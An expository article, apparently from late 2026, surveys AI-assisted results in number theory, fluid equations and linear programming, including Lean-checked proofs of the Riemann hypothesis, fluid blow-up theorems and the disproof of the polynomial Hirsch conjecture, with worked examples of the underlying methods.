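Faltings had replaced "no solutions" with "finitely many". The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis in a similar way. It is the claim that, for some number θ below 1, no zero has a real part greater than θ. The Riemann hypothesis is the same claim with θ = 1/2.

For over a century nobody could prove this for any θ. In the 1890s Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin showed that zeros keep a certain distance from the line where the real part is 1, but the distance he proved shrinks like 1/log T as the height T grows. In a result announced on 6 October 2026, OpenAI's model proved the statement with θ = 7/8, and by another route with θ = 11/12. Up to logarithmic factors, the error in counting primes up to 10²⁴ is at most 10²¹ with θ = 7/8, and at most 10¹² under the full hypothesis. In *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*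 (Quanta Magazine, 2026), the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł says that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one.

The proof depends on work about cubic Gauss sums, which at first seem unrelated to zeros. For a prime p that is one more than a multiple of 3, the cubic Gauss sum is the total of cos(2πn³/p) for n from 0 to p − 1. For p = 7 the cubes leave remainder 0 once, 1 three times and 6 three times, so the sum is 1 + 6 cos(2π/7), or about 4.74. The sum always lies between −2√p and 2√p. Kummer noticed in 1846 that it tends to be positive for small primes. In 1978 Samuel Patterson conjectured how large this bias is in the long run. If each sum is divided by 2√p and the results are added for the primes up to X, the total should be about X^(5/6)/log X. Roger Heath-Brown used a tool he built, the cubic large sieve, to show that the total is not much bigger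 than X^(5/6), as Quanta Magazine (2022) explains. He thought that improving the sieve would settle the conjecture. Alexander Dunn and Radziwiłł instead proved the conjecture with a corrected version of the sieve, and found that the improvement Heath-Brown expected is impossible. Both findings assume the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to a family of functions related to ζ.

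OpenAI's proof uses their tools but not that assumption. "Seeing our tools used in OpenAI's proof was unexpected," Dunn says in Georgia Tech's *Dunn's Research Contributes to OpenAI's Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof works in the number system that contains the cube roots of 1, where cubic Gauss sums have special structure. *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ(i)* (2026) gives a shorter version that uses fourth powers and the system containing i, but its θ, 599/600, is much weaker. Proofs about ζ(s) can use a larger system because that system's zeta function is ζ(s) times another function that is finite everywhere, so the product is zero wherever ζ(s) is.

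*Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* appeared in October 2026, when it was reasonable to hope that someone would lower θ from 7/8 to 1/2. Dunn thought it too early to say whether the paper's method could help with the full hypothesis. Six weeks later, Alpöge and Claude reached 1/2 with a different method. Nobody has proved that the earlier method cannot also reach it.

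The weaker theorem became useful when others extended the new proof. *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* (Thorner, 2026) had carried the theorem over to every number field, that is, every system made by adding roots of a polynomial to the rationals. On 29 November, *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) proved the full statement for a large class of these fields. The original proof of the Riemann hypothesis had needed only the classical zero-free region, which is de la Vallée Poussin's type of result, and the extension used a quasi-Riemann theorem with θ = 31/32 in its place.

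### Counting points on curves

The analogue replaces the primes with points on a curve. One example is y² = x³ + x + 1 modulo 5, where the only squares are 0, 1 and 4. For x = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 the right-hand side is 1, 3, 1, 1, 4. The value 3 is not a square, so it gives no solutions, and each of the others gives two. With the point at infinity, the curve has 9 points. The expected number is 5 + 1 = 6, so the difference is 3, within the theorem's bound of 2√5, or about 4.47.

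To see why this deserves the name of Riemann, count points in larger fields as well. For every n there is a field with 5ⁿ elements that contains arithmetic modulo 5. The number of points over it is

5ⁿ + 1 − αⁿ − βⁿ, where α and β are (−3 ± i√11)/2.

For n = 1 this gives 9, and for n = 2 it gives 27. The curve has a zeta function, which is zero exactly when 5ˢ equals α or β. Both have absolute value √5, which is 5 to the power 1/2, so every zero has real part 1/2. If the absolute value of α were larger than √5, the αⁿ term in the error would outgrow every multiple of √(5ⁿ). As with the primes, the zeros have real part 1/2 exactly when the errors stay near the square root of the main term.

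Helmut Hasse proved the theorem for elliptic curves in the 1930s, and Weil proved it for all curves in the 1940s. Over a field with q elements, the difference is at most 2g√q, where the whole number g, the genus, measures how complicated the curve is. Weil then conjectured a version for equations in any number of variables, and Pierre Deligne completed its proof in the 1970s. So within finite fields, each special case led to the next. The argument did not carry over to ζ, because Weil's proof uses the surface formed by all pairs of points on the curve, and mathematicians could not find a usable counterpart of that surface for the whole numbers.

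### Stepanov's polynomial

In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a more elementary proof for certain curves, and Bombieri and others extended it to the rest. Suppose the curve is y² = f(x) over a field with q elements, where q is a large prime. An x gives two points when f(x) is a nonzero square, which happens exactly when f(x) to the power (q − 1)/2 is 1. Bounding the number of points on the curve reduces to bounding the number of these "good" x.

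Stepanov constructed a nonzero polynomial that vanishes to a high order M at every good x, which means that (x − a)ᴹ divides it for every good value a. A nonzero polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with multiplicity, so there are at most D/M good values. For example, if a polynomial of degree 1,000 vanishes to order 10 at every good x, there are at most 100 good values.

The difficulty is finding such a polynomial of low degree without knowing which x are good. Stepanov left the coefficients unknown and required the polynomial and its first M − 1 derivatives to vanish at all good x. Two facts about finite fields make this possible. Every x in the field satisfies x^q = x, so high powers reduce to low ones. The derivative of x^q is qx^(q−1), which is zero because q counts as zero in the field, so x^q behaves like a constant when we differentiate. The requirements then reduce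 to homogeneous linear equations. There are fewer equations than unknown coefficients, so there is always a solution in which some coefficient is not zero. A separate argument shows that the polynomial itself is not zero.

The resulting bound on the number of good x is q/2 plus an error of roughly q/M + M. The error is smallest, about √q, when M is about √q. If M = 1, so that the polynomial is only required to vanish at each good x, the error is about q and the bound is useless.

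Stepanov's method gives only upper bounds on the number of points, but for this kind of curve a lower bound follows from applying the method to a partner curve. For example, 2 is not a square modulo 5, so for every x modulo 5 the curves y² = x³ + x + 1 and 2y² = x³ + x + 1 have exactly two solutions between them. Including the point at infinity on each, the first curve has 9 points and the partner has 3, for a total of 12. Because the total is fixed, an upper bound for the partner gives a lower bound for the first curve.

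### Multiplicity for whole numbers

By Alpöge's account, his work with Claude began in a toy setting of this kind. They were trying to combine two ideas there, one of which had already given a surprisingly simple proof of Weil's and Deligne's theorems that used only the sign of one term. He had also recognised an argument among OpenAI's published results as Stepanov's method without multiplicity. His timeline starts on 6 October 2026 with a determinant that plays the part of Stepanov's polynomial. (A determinant is a number computed from a square table of numbers.)

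The missing ingredient was multiplicity. Over a finite field, "vanishes to order M" is a statement about derivatives, but nobody knows a good way to differentiate a whole number such as 9. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute among automorphic forms, which are modular forms and their higher-dimensional relatives. The simplest theta function is the series 1 + 2q + 2q⁴ + 2q⁹ + ⋯, whose exponents are the squares, and it has a lot of hidden symmetry. If you integrate an automorphic form against a suitable theta function, you get an automorphic form for a different group of symmetries. Number theorists call this a theta lift, and they can apply several in a row. Alpöge recalls that once they had the counterpart of double vanishing, each further lift added more multiplicity. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, which corresponds to Stepanov's choice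 of M, about √q, in the toy setting.

This is one participant's hurried recollection. He says that Claude was far ahead of him near the end, and that he is paraphrasing Claude on the parts of the theory he has little mastery of. But descriptions of the finished proof support the central points. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a guide that links each step to the code, includes chains of about √x theta lifts. Axiom Math describes a determinant of repeated theta lifts that the proof bounds from above and from below.

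A small example suggests how a determinant can limit a sum over primes. A nonzero whole number divisible by 2³, 5² and 7 is at least 1,400. More generally, an upper bound on a nonzero whole number gives an upper bound on the sum of log p over the primes that divide it, with each prime counted as many times as it divides the number. Alpöge's timeline has a step of this type on 9 October, where certain values of theta functions turn out to be divisible by high powers of primes.

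The finished proof also uses a great deal that has no counterpart in Stepanov's argument, including Galois representations attached to automorphic forms and bounds of a type that comes from Iwasawa theory. All of this serves one estimate. Let Λ(n) be log p if n is a power of the prime p and 0 otherwise, and let

G(y) = the sum of Λ(n)(y/n − 1) over all n up to y, minus y log y, plus (1 + γ)y,

where γ here is Euler's constant, about 0.577. G measures how far the primes stray from their expected distribution. The Riemann hypothesis forces G(y) to stay within about 0.046√y of log 2π, apart from tiny corrections. At y = 10, G is 1.861 and log 2π is 1.838, a difference of 0.023 where the limit is 0.146. The proof establishes something weaker, and only from above. For every small ε, it shows that certain positive combinations of sums like G are at most x^(1/2 + 9ε) at every point x of arbitrarily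 late windows, each of which runs from some Y to Y^(3/2).

An upper bound on G is enough because a zero with real part 0.9 would add a wave of size about y^0.9 to G, and a wave that swings far below 0 also swings far above it, which would violate the bound. Landau turned this idea into a theorem. Since the zeros are symmetric about the line, excluding those to the right of it also excludes those to the left. Number theorists knew this analytic half of the argument well before 2026 but lacked the estimate.

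### Checked, but not yet understood

Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no readable paper, because the written versions ran to over 250,000 pages. It also proves the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of ζ used to study primes by their remainders. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists four questions to ask of any such release, which Buzzard had posted eight days before this one. The first is about meaning, since the theorem written in Lean has to be the one that mathematicians had in mind. The others are about the code, which must compile, must prove that theorem, and must not succeed only because of a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step.

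Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files had compiled by 21 November, that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second kernel, which other programmers wrote independently, accepted the proof. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which six kernels have accepted.

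The readable accounts so far explain the analytic half better than the arithmetic half. Rubinstein's own 265-page guide to the proof derives the hypothesis from the main inequality, but reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements and leaves them all to the Lean proof. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation from a single average over primes, sampled at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on, and says that she does not derive the arithmetic bound it needs. So mathematicians know that the estimate is true and can follow why it implies the hypothesis, but nobody has yet published a readable explanation of why the long chain of lifts produces it. According to Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist whom Torres cites, the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years.

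Experts disagree about whether this was a good way to release a proof. Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to publish a proof that its author did not fully understand. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) rejects that criticism in *Initial Thoughts on RH* and compares Alpöge to someone who found a book containing the proof and took it off the shelf for everyone to try to read. Alpöge expects much shorter arguments soon, while Aaronson expects that it will take years to distil the ideas.

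## Blow-up in fluid equations: removing an added force step by step

On 20 November 2026, the day Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he also published two results about fluids. *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations* (2026), by Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Matei Coiculescu, proves that an ideal fluid, one without viscosity, can break down in finite time without an outside force. In separate work, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the same for a viscous fluid, a question that had been open for about 90 years. Earlier results on fluids had assumed an outside force, which mathematicians could weaken by degrees, and for the ideal fluid they eventually removed it entirely.

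### The equations and the prize

Let u be the velocity of the fluid at each point and time, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force. The Navier–Stokes equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with div u = 0.

The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the right side is the sum of the forces on it. The condition div u = 0 means no parcel changes its volume. If ν = 0, these are the Euler equations.

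Suppose that a fluid starts with finite energy and a smooth velocity, one with derivatives of every order. The flow blows up if it stops being smooth after a finite time. In a Navier–Stokes flow, this means the speed becomes infinite somewhere. J. Thomas Beale, Tosio Kato and Andrew Majda proved that an Euler flow stays smooth as long as its maximum vorticity, added up over time, is finite. Vorticity measures how fast the fluid spins at each point. In an Euler flow, it can become infinite while the speed stays bounded, as happens in the November solution.

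In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the Navier–Stokes equations have solutions in a generalised sense, but he did not prove that these solutions stay smooth. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question of smoothness one of its million-dollar problems, and it would accept a proof of any one of four statements. Under statements A and B, every flow without an outside force stays smooth, in infinite space or in a periodic box respectively. Under statements C and D, some smooth force makes a smooth flow blow up. A proof of C would win the prize without showing whether A is true.

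### Why the two-dimensional proof fails

In a two-dimensional flow without viscosity, each parcel of fluid keeps its vorticity. The maximum vorticity therefore never changes, and the flow stays smooth. Viscosity only spreads vorticity out, so a viscous flow stays smooth too.

In three dimensions the flow can also stretch vorticity. If it pulls a thin spinning column to twice its length, the cross-section halves and the column spins twice as fast. A flat flow can't do this because it has no third direction to pull in. Stretching may speed itself up, because its rate depends on how steeply the velocity varies, which is roughly as large as the vorticity ω. In the worst case dω/dt = ω². If ω starts at 1, it equals 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1. For a long time nobody knew whether a real flow could keep its stretching aligned with the vorticity well enough to do this.

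The known bounds are too weak to show that viscosity prevents blow-up. If u(x, t) solves the Navier–Stokes equations without a force, so does λu(λx, λ²t) for every λ > 0. With λ = 1,000, the new flow is a thousand times smaller and a thousand times faster. Its squared speed is λ² times larger, but it occupies λ³ times less volume, so it has only a thousandth of the energy. Essentially the only general bound on large flows is that a fluid cannot gain energy without an outside force. This bound is weakest at the small scales where a blow-up would happen, and mathematicians call such a bound supercritical. In two dimensions, the area shrinks only by a factor of λ², so the smaller, faster flow has as much energy as the original.

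### An altered equation that blows up

Tao (2014), in *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. He wrote the equation as

∂u/∂t = Δu + B(u, u),

where B combines the effects of transport and pressure. B does no net work on the fluid, so the energy falls by exactly the amount that viscosity removes. This is the energy identity. Tao replaced B with an average of rotated and filtered copies of itself. The new equation satisfies the energy identity and essentially all the usual upper estimates on the size of B, but some of its smooth solutions blow up in finite time.

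No proof of smoothness for the true equation can rely on the energy identity and those estimates alone, because the same proof would apply to Tao's equation, where its conclusion is false. The Epstein zeta function is a similar check on attempts to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Other mathematicians had already found blow-up in altered equations, but those equations either lacked the energy identity or were models of flows in five or more dimensions. Tao's theorem resembles the barriers of complexity theory, although it does not rule out proofs that use finer properties of B.

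The theorem also made blow-up look more likely. Tao had designed his averaged interactions somewhat like an electronic circuit, so that energy gathers at one scale and then moves abruptly to a finer one, with each step faster than the last. He wrote that the method suggested a possible route to blow-up for the true equations, and that he was "increasingly inclined to believe" that blow-up occurs, though only for very few starting flows. The later successful proofs used other mechanisms.

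### Errors that a force can absorb

You can easily make a fluid blow up if you can choose any force. You can take a velocity field that becomes infinite at t = 1, put it into the equation, and let f be the force needed to balance it. Normally f becomes infinite too, so this shows nothing. A forced blow-up is interesting only if the force is smoother than the flow, and ideally f = 0.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa found a systematic way to control the force. *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades* (Laín-Sanclemente, 2026) describes their method, which builds the flow from infinitely many layers of ripples, each much finer than the last. The force creates each layer in a weak form, the previous layer amplifies it, and it then amplifies the next one, with each step taking less time than the one before. A layer's vorticity is about its speed times its frequency. If layer n has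 speed 2⁻ⁿ and frequency 4ⁿ, the speeds add up to 1, while the vorticities 2ⁿ grow without limit.

Each layer approximately obeys a much simpler equation, because its ripples are shaped so that they hardly interact with themselves and are so fine that the larger flow around them looks almost linear. This reduces the fluid equation to a chain of ordinary differential equations, and the force absorbs the errors.

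How smooth the force is depends on how small these errors are. Suppose one layer leaves an error of size 10⁻⁹ with frequency 10⁶. Each derivative multiplies the size by about the frequency, so the first derivative has size 10⁻³ but the second has size 10³. If finer layers follow the same pattern, with an error of size q^(−3/2) at frequency q, the force has a first derivative everywhere but its second derivatives grow without limit. In 2023, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa made a three-dimensional Euler flow blow up with a force just short of this smoothness. Standard theory still guarantees a smooth flow for a short time under such a force, so the singularity is not simply built into the force.

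To make the force smoother, they repeatedly added small layers that cancel the roughest part of the error. If the number of repeats grows without limit as the blow-up approaches, the errors become smaller than every power of 1/q and the force is smooth. This works only if the first version of the force is already regular enough. In 2024 they did this for an analogous equation, which describes fluid seeping through a porous material. Zheng's *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) describes another extension, by the two of them and Fan Zheng, to fluids with a much weakened form of viscosity, where the force was still rough.

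Alpöge and Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, found a variant of the method that produces blow-up with a smooth force in the Euler equations and the Boussinesq equations, which describe a fluid whose density varies. They released the results with Lean proofs in early September 2026. In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, Tao (2026) judged that extending the results to the Navier–Stokes equations and removing the force now looked feasible in the near future.

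### A spinning thread of fluid

OpenAI announced a smoothly forced Navier–Stokes blow-up on 8 September, the day after Tao's post. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company had also given its agents easier problems, including the Euler equations without a force, which about 100 agents solved in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution, which fits Pólya's advice to use the solution of a related problem. About 10,000 agents finished the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about whether his work with Alpöge influenced OpenAI's. OpenAI says it did not, according to Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

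The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force sets it moving. Near one point it forms a vortex that spirals inward and becomes longer relative to its width. If s = 1 − t is the time left before blow-up, the radius of the core shrinks like s^(1/2), its length shrinks like s^(1/2 − h), and its speed grows like s^(−1/2 − h), where h is a positive number below 1/100. The energy of the core is roughly its squared speed times its volume, or s^(1/2 − 3h), which goes to zero. The speed therefore becomes infinite while the energy stays finite.

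This vortex solves the equation only approximately. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, split the error into two parts. One part, in a ring around the core, is not small, and no smooth force could absorb it. Rapid pulses cancel it, because the product of two oscillating velocities can have a nonzero average, just as sin² averages 1/2. The other part vanishes faster than any power of s, as the function e^(−1/s) does. At s = 0.01 that function is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and all its derivatives tend to zero with s. An error like this can go into the force, which stays smooth right up to the blow-up.

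The theorem proves statements C and D, which is enough for the prize under the official rules, although OpenAI said it would not claim the money. Howlett's second article, *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls the use of a force a "controversial loophole".

### Why nobody could just delete the force

The force was now smooth, and in some places almost zero. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, 2026) proved that no small repair can remove the force from a construction that has the same growth rates as OpenAI's vortex and, like it, a core that is exactly symmetric about an axis.

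Their argument uses analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near every point, so their values in a small region determine them everywhere. If the force is zero, a classical theorem shows that the flow is analytic in space at every moment before the blow-up. An analytic flow that is symmetric in the core must be symmetric everywhere. Constantin and colleagues proved that a fully symmetric flow with these growth rates stays smooth, which contradicts the blow-up. OpenAI's force avoids the contradiction because it is smooth but not analytic.

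The force provably cannot be removed from OpenAI's construction. Any blow-up without a force must lack its exact symmetry or have different growth rates.

### Putting every layer in at the start

The layers for the Euler equations had no such defect. In the forced version, the force creates each layer when it is needed. Without a force, all the layers must be present from the beginning, as ripples small enough for the starting flow to be smooth. Their sizes must therefore be smaller than every power of 1/q, as the errors in a smooth force are. The difficulty is now to keep the starting flow smooth instead of the force, and very strong amplification of the ripples overcomes it.

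Alpöge and colleagues start with a steady flow in which parallel sheets of fluid slide past one another, and add waves that this flow can amplify. Each wave turns as it grows, and by the time it is strong, it has become a sliding flow with the right direction to amplify the next wave. Each wave grows by a factor of at least a constant times e^(1/√ε), where ε is a small number that measures the relative strength of two parts of the background flow. This exponential is about 22,000 for ε = 0.01 and about 485 million for ε = 0.0025, so a smaller ε at each step makes the next wave grow more.

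A flow that amplifies waves also amplifies errors, and there is no longer a force to absorb them. For example, the equation b′ = 20b + 0.001 includes a small persistent error of 0.001. Over times from 0 to 1, if b starts at 0, it ends above 24,000. If b starts at −0.00005, the two terms cancel and b stays constant. Alpöge and colleagues similarly choose the starting velocity of each correction so that, to a first approximation, every particle ends up where it would have been without the correction. This condition determines the starting velocity uniquely as long as the pressure does not curve too sharply in one direction. An ordinary sine wave would violate that limit, so they use a wave with thin layers of steep change separated by wide, gentle stretches.

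OpenAI's September proof for the same equations also adds oscillating layers and corrects each one until the flow solves the equations exactly. Zheng (2026) explains how the proof ends in *Finite-time blowup of the Euler equation without forcing*. The starting ripples add up to one smooth starting flow. If that flow stayed smooth up to the limiting time, it would stay close to the flows with finitely many layers, but those flows get steeper without limit. This proves that the flow blows up but doesn't show where. The November solution blows up at a known point and stays smooth everywhere else.

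### Walls and computer-found profiles

Most work on blow-up had followed another strategy, which is to look for a flow that keeps its shape while it shrinks and speeds up. For a blow-up at time T, such a self-similar flow might have the form

u(x, t) = U(x/√(T − t))/√(T − t),

which leaves only one fixed profile U to find. This strategy also produced restricted results with adjustable assumptions. In 2021 Tarek Elgindi proved blow-up for Euler flows in the whole of space without a force, but the starting velocity was not smooth. Its first derivatives changed by up to about dᵅ over a distance d, for some small α > 0. By 2026 Jiajie Chen had proved a similar result for every α below 1/3. But for flows that, like Elgindi's, do not swirl around their axis, older theorems guarantee smoothness when α is above 1/3, so improving α could never lead to smooth starting data.

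Chen and Thomas Hou had removed that defect in 2022 by adding a wall. Guo Luo and Hou had earlier seen signs of a blow-up at the wall of a cylinder in computer simulations of a fluid. Chen and Hou started from an approximate profile of this type and proved a blow-up using computer-assisted estimates. The wall helps confine the singularity, but it cannot be gradually weakened as a force can, and nobody extended their proof to open space.

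Researchers also used computers to search for profiles without a wall. In *Stable Singularity of the Euler Equations on R³ without forcing* (2026), Anima Anandkumar of Caltech describes a candidate that her group found by training a neural network to satisfy the equations. Tao (2026) pointed out the next day that the group had not proved the candidate was stable, and that doing so might still take an enormous effort. Stability matters because it shows that an exact solution exists near an approximate one. Similarly, 2 must have a square root within 0.0043 of 1.41, because 1.41² is 0.0119 less than 2 and the slope of x² is at least 2.82 for x above 1.41. For a fluid, a stability estimate serves the same purpose as the bound on the slope.

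The Euler proof with layers needed no wall or computed profile, but the Navier–Stokes proof of 20 November used a computed solution. Jindřich Nečas, Michael Růžička and Vladimír Šverák, and later Tai-Peng Tsai, had ruled out most exactly self-similar blow-ups for the Navier–Stokes equations without a force. Their theorems cover flows that look the same at every moment after rescaling. A discretely self-similar flow repeats its shape only at certain moments, each time smaller and faster, and can change in between. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao describes how Alpöge and Buckmaster built an approximate solution of this type numerically and then used rigorous perturbation theory to find an exact one. He calls this one of the expected paths to the result. The proof has a Lean version, though Tao thought the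 written paper still needed work.

A force of zero is smooth, so the November theorem also gives a blow-up with a smooth force. But according to Tao, its proof did not start from OpenAI's vortex and remove the force. Its method is closer to Chen and Hou's work with the wall, which answered a different version of the question for a different equation.

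## Linear programming: special cases that pointed the right way and the wrong way

Fluids stay smooth in two dimensions, but that case was a misleading guide to three. The Hirsch conjecture, about the geometry behind linear programming, had many more true special cases and was also false. Linear programming is one of the most widely used techniques in computing. Another question in the field, about how quickly an algorithm can solve such problems, also had a growing list of solved special cases, and the general answer agreed with them. OpenAI settled what remained of both questions on 24 November 2026.

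### Corners and edges

A linear program is the problem of making a linear quantity as large as possible within linear limits. Suppose a workshop earns $20 for each chair and $30 for each table, and can make at most 6 chairs, 5 tables and 8 pieces altogether in a day. The allowed combinations of chairs and tables form a polygon with corners at (0, 0), (6, 0), (6, 2), (3, 5) and (0, 5), and some corner is always at least as good as every other point.

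The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in the 1940s, starts at a corner and moves along edges to better corners until no neighbouring corner is better. From (0, 0) it might go to (0, 5), worth $150, and then to (3, 5), worth $210. The other neighbour of (3, 5) is worth only $180, so the method stops. Because the region is convex, a corner worth more than its neighbours is worth more than every other corner.

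With d variables, the region is a polyhedron in d dimensions, and its flat sides are called faces. A polyhedron that does not stretch to infinity is called a polytope. A cube in d dimensions has 2d faces but 2ᵈ corners, so for d = 100 it has 200 faces and about 10³⁰ corners. The simplex method can be fast only if there is a short route to the best corner.

In 1957 Warren Hirsch suggested to Dantzig that if a polyhedron has n faces in d dimensions, a route of at most n − d edges connects any two corners. An ordinary cube has n = 6 and d = 3, and its opposite corners are 3 edges apart. No shorter route exists because three faces meet at each corner, opposite corners share none of them, and each step replaces only one face with another. In general, if a polytope has 2d faces and d of them meet at every corner, two corners without a common face are at least d steps apart. If the conjecture is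 true, d steps are enough. Victor Klee and David Walkup proved in 1967 that if the conjecture holds whenever n = 2d, it holds for all polytopes.

### The cases that held

Klee proved the conjecture in three dimensions. If a polytope has n faces, with three meeting at each corner, Euler's formula gives it 2n − 4 corners. Any two corners are connected by three routes that share only their endpoints. Together these routes pass through at most the other 2n − 6 corners, so the shortest passes through at most a third of them and has at most 2n/3 − 1 edges. For n = 6 this bound is 3, as in the cube, and for larger n it is less than the conjectured n − 3. The argument works because there are so few corners. A polytope with 20 faces can have at most 36 corners in three dimensions, but it can have 170 in four.

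Other mathematicians proved the conjecture for every polytope with n − d at most 6, the last case with a computer's help. *A Curved-Path Refinement of the Kalai–Kleitman Diameter Bound* (2026) lists these results among the positive evidence.

Denis Naddef proved the Hirsch conjecture in 1989 for polytopes whose corners have only 0s and 1s as coordinates. These polytopes are common in practice because 0 and 1 can stand for "no" and "yes". Take two corners u and v, and suppose u has a 0 in some position where v has a 1. Since u does not have the largest possible value there, some edge from u leads to a corner with a larger value, which must be 1. That corner and v both lie in the face where the coordinate is 1, which has a lower dimension than the polytope. Repeating this within the face reaches v in at most d steps, which is within Hirsch's bound if n is at least 2d. If n is smaller, any two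 corners share a face, and the same argument applies inside that face.

If corners could also have the coordinate 1/2, a step might stop halfway and the count would fail. Sanità (2026), in *Polynomial sequences of Simplex pivots on 0/1-polytopes*, proved a stronger result that depends on the same feature. When more than d faces meet at a corner, the simplex method may take many steps that change its list of faces without leaving the corner. Sanità showed that some sequence of at most about d³ steps reaches the best corner, even counting these steps. The proof uses the 0s and 1s in only one lemma, which shows that, for a given target, the smallest part of the polytope's surface (or the whole polytope) containing both the current corner and the target determines the current corner. That part shows which coordinates agree with the target's, and each of the others must have the opposite value.

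Karim Adiprasito and Bruno Benedetti added flag polytopes in 2014. In these, d faces meet at every corner, and any faces that meet in pairs also share a common point. A cube is flag, but a triangular prism is not, because its three side faces meet in pairs without sharing a common point. *Diameter bounds for complexes that are close to flag* (2026) extends the result to nearby shapes, with bounds that depend on how far a shape is from being flag.

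### A spindle in five dimensions

Three classical counterexamples to variants of the conjecture were early warnings (Santos 2012, *Hirsch Wars Episode I*). Klee and Walkup found one in 1967, an unbounded four-dimensional polyhedron with 8 faces and two corners that are 5 edges apart, where the conjectured bound is 4 (Ziegler 2012). Closing it off with a ninth face raises the bound to 5 and removes the violation, so the conjecture for polytopes remained open. Michael Todd later disproved a version in which every step must improve the objective, and Peter Mani and Walkup disproved a topological version.

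In 2010 Francisco Santos disproved the conjecture itself. He used a spindle, a polytope with two special corners, called tips, such that every face contains exactly one of them. His spindle has 5 dimensions and 48 faces, and its tips are 6 steps apart, well within Hirsch's bound of 43. But Santos proved that any spindle with more than 2d faces can be turned into one with one more dimension, one more face and tips at least one step further apart. Each round increases the distance but leaves the bound, n − d, unchanged. After 38 rounds the spindle has 43 dimensions and 86 faces, and its tips are at least 44 steps apart, one more than the conjecture allows. Benjamin Matschke, Santos and Christophe Weibel then found a five-dimensional spindle with only 25 faces, which gives a counterexample in dimension 20 with 40 faces and a distance of 21.

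The counterexamples depend on a spindle whose tips are more steps apart than its dimension. Santos, Tamon Stephen and Hugh Thomas proved that no such spindle exists in four dimensions. A polytope whose corners have only 0s and 1s as coordinates can't be one either, because any two of its corners are at most d steps apart. Even with a suitable spindle, the violation appears only after many dimensions are added. The conjecture had been checked only up to n − d = 6, and the smaller counterexample has n − d = 20.

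Each proof of a special case relied on a feature that keeps routes short, such as a small number of corners or coordinates with only two values, so people would have found the same proofs even if the conjecture were false in general. Pólya thought that cases that agree with a claim make it more credible, but these cases added only a little credibility. The failed variants deserved more weight, because each differed from the conjecture in only one respect and two of them failed at just 4 dimensions and 8 faces.

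### The polynomial version

Santos's polytopes exceed the bound by only about 5%, and taking products of them gives infinitely many examples without increasing that percentage. So mathematicians asked whether some polynomial in n and d bounds the distance, which is known as the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The combinatorialist Gil Kalai ran an open online collaboration on it in 2010.

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is true in any fixed dimension. David Larman proved in 1970 that the distance is at most 2ᵈ⁻³ times n, which for d = 43 is about a trillion times n. That factor grows exponentially with d, so proving the conjecture in each dimension separately did not prove it in general. Kalai and Daniel Kleitman found a much better bound for large d in 1992, but its exponent on n still grew with log d. A later refinement, (n − d) to the power log₂ d, allows about 700 million steps for a polytope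 with 86 faces in 43 dimensions, where Hirsch's bound is 43. The true maximum could have been almost anywhere between the two. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, recalls that researchers in the field disagreed about the conjecture and that most would not have bet either way.

OpenAI's model proved that the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false. The distances in its polytopes grow faster than any fixed power of n, although the dimension grows more slowly than every power of n. The distances would still grow faster than any polynomial if one step could join any two corners on a common part of the surface of dimension s, where s may grow with n, but more slowly than every power of n. Ordinary edges are the case s = 1. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, states the theorem for d-dimensional polytopes with exactly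 2d faces, the same number as a d-dimensional cube.

The smallest polytope in the construction has dimension 10^(10¹⁹), according to Huiberts, who got the figure from an AI model. No computer search would have found a polytope that large. Before November, every known counterexample exceeded Hirsch's original bound by a small constant factor, which was consistent with a polynomial bound but weak evidence for one.

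### Ignoring the size of the numbers

Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that linear programming can be solved in polynomial time, and Narendra Karmarkar found a more practical method in 1984. But the number of steps in both methods grows with the number of digits in the input. For example, if the values at the best and second-best corners differ by one part in 10⁵⁰, a method that halves its error at each step needs about 166 steps to tell them apart. If they differ by one part in 10¹⁰⁰, it needs twice as many, even though the program has the same number of variables and constraints.

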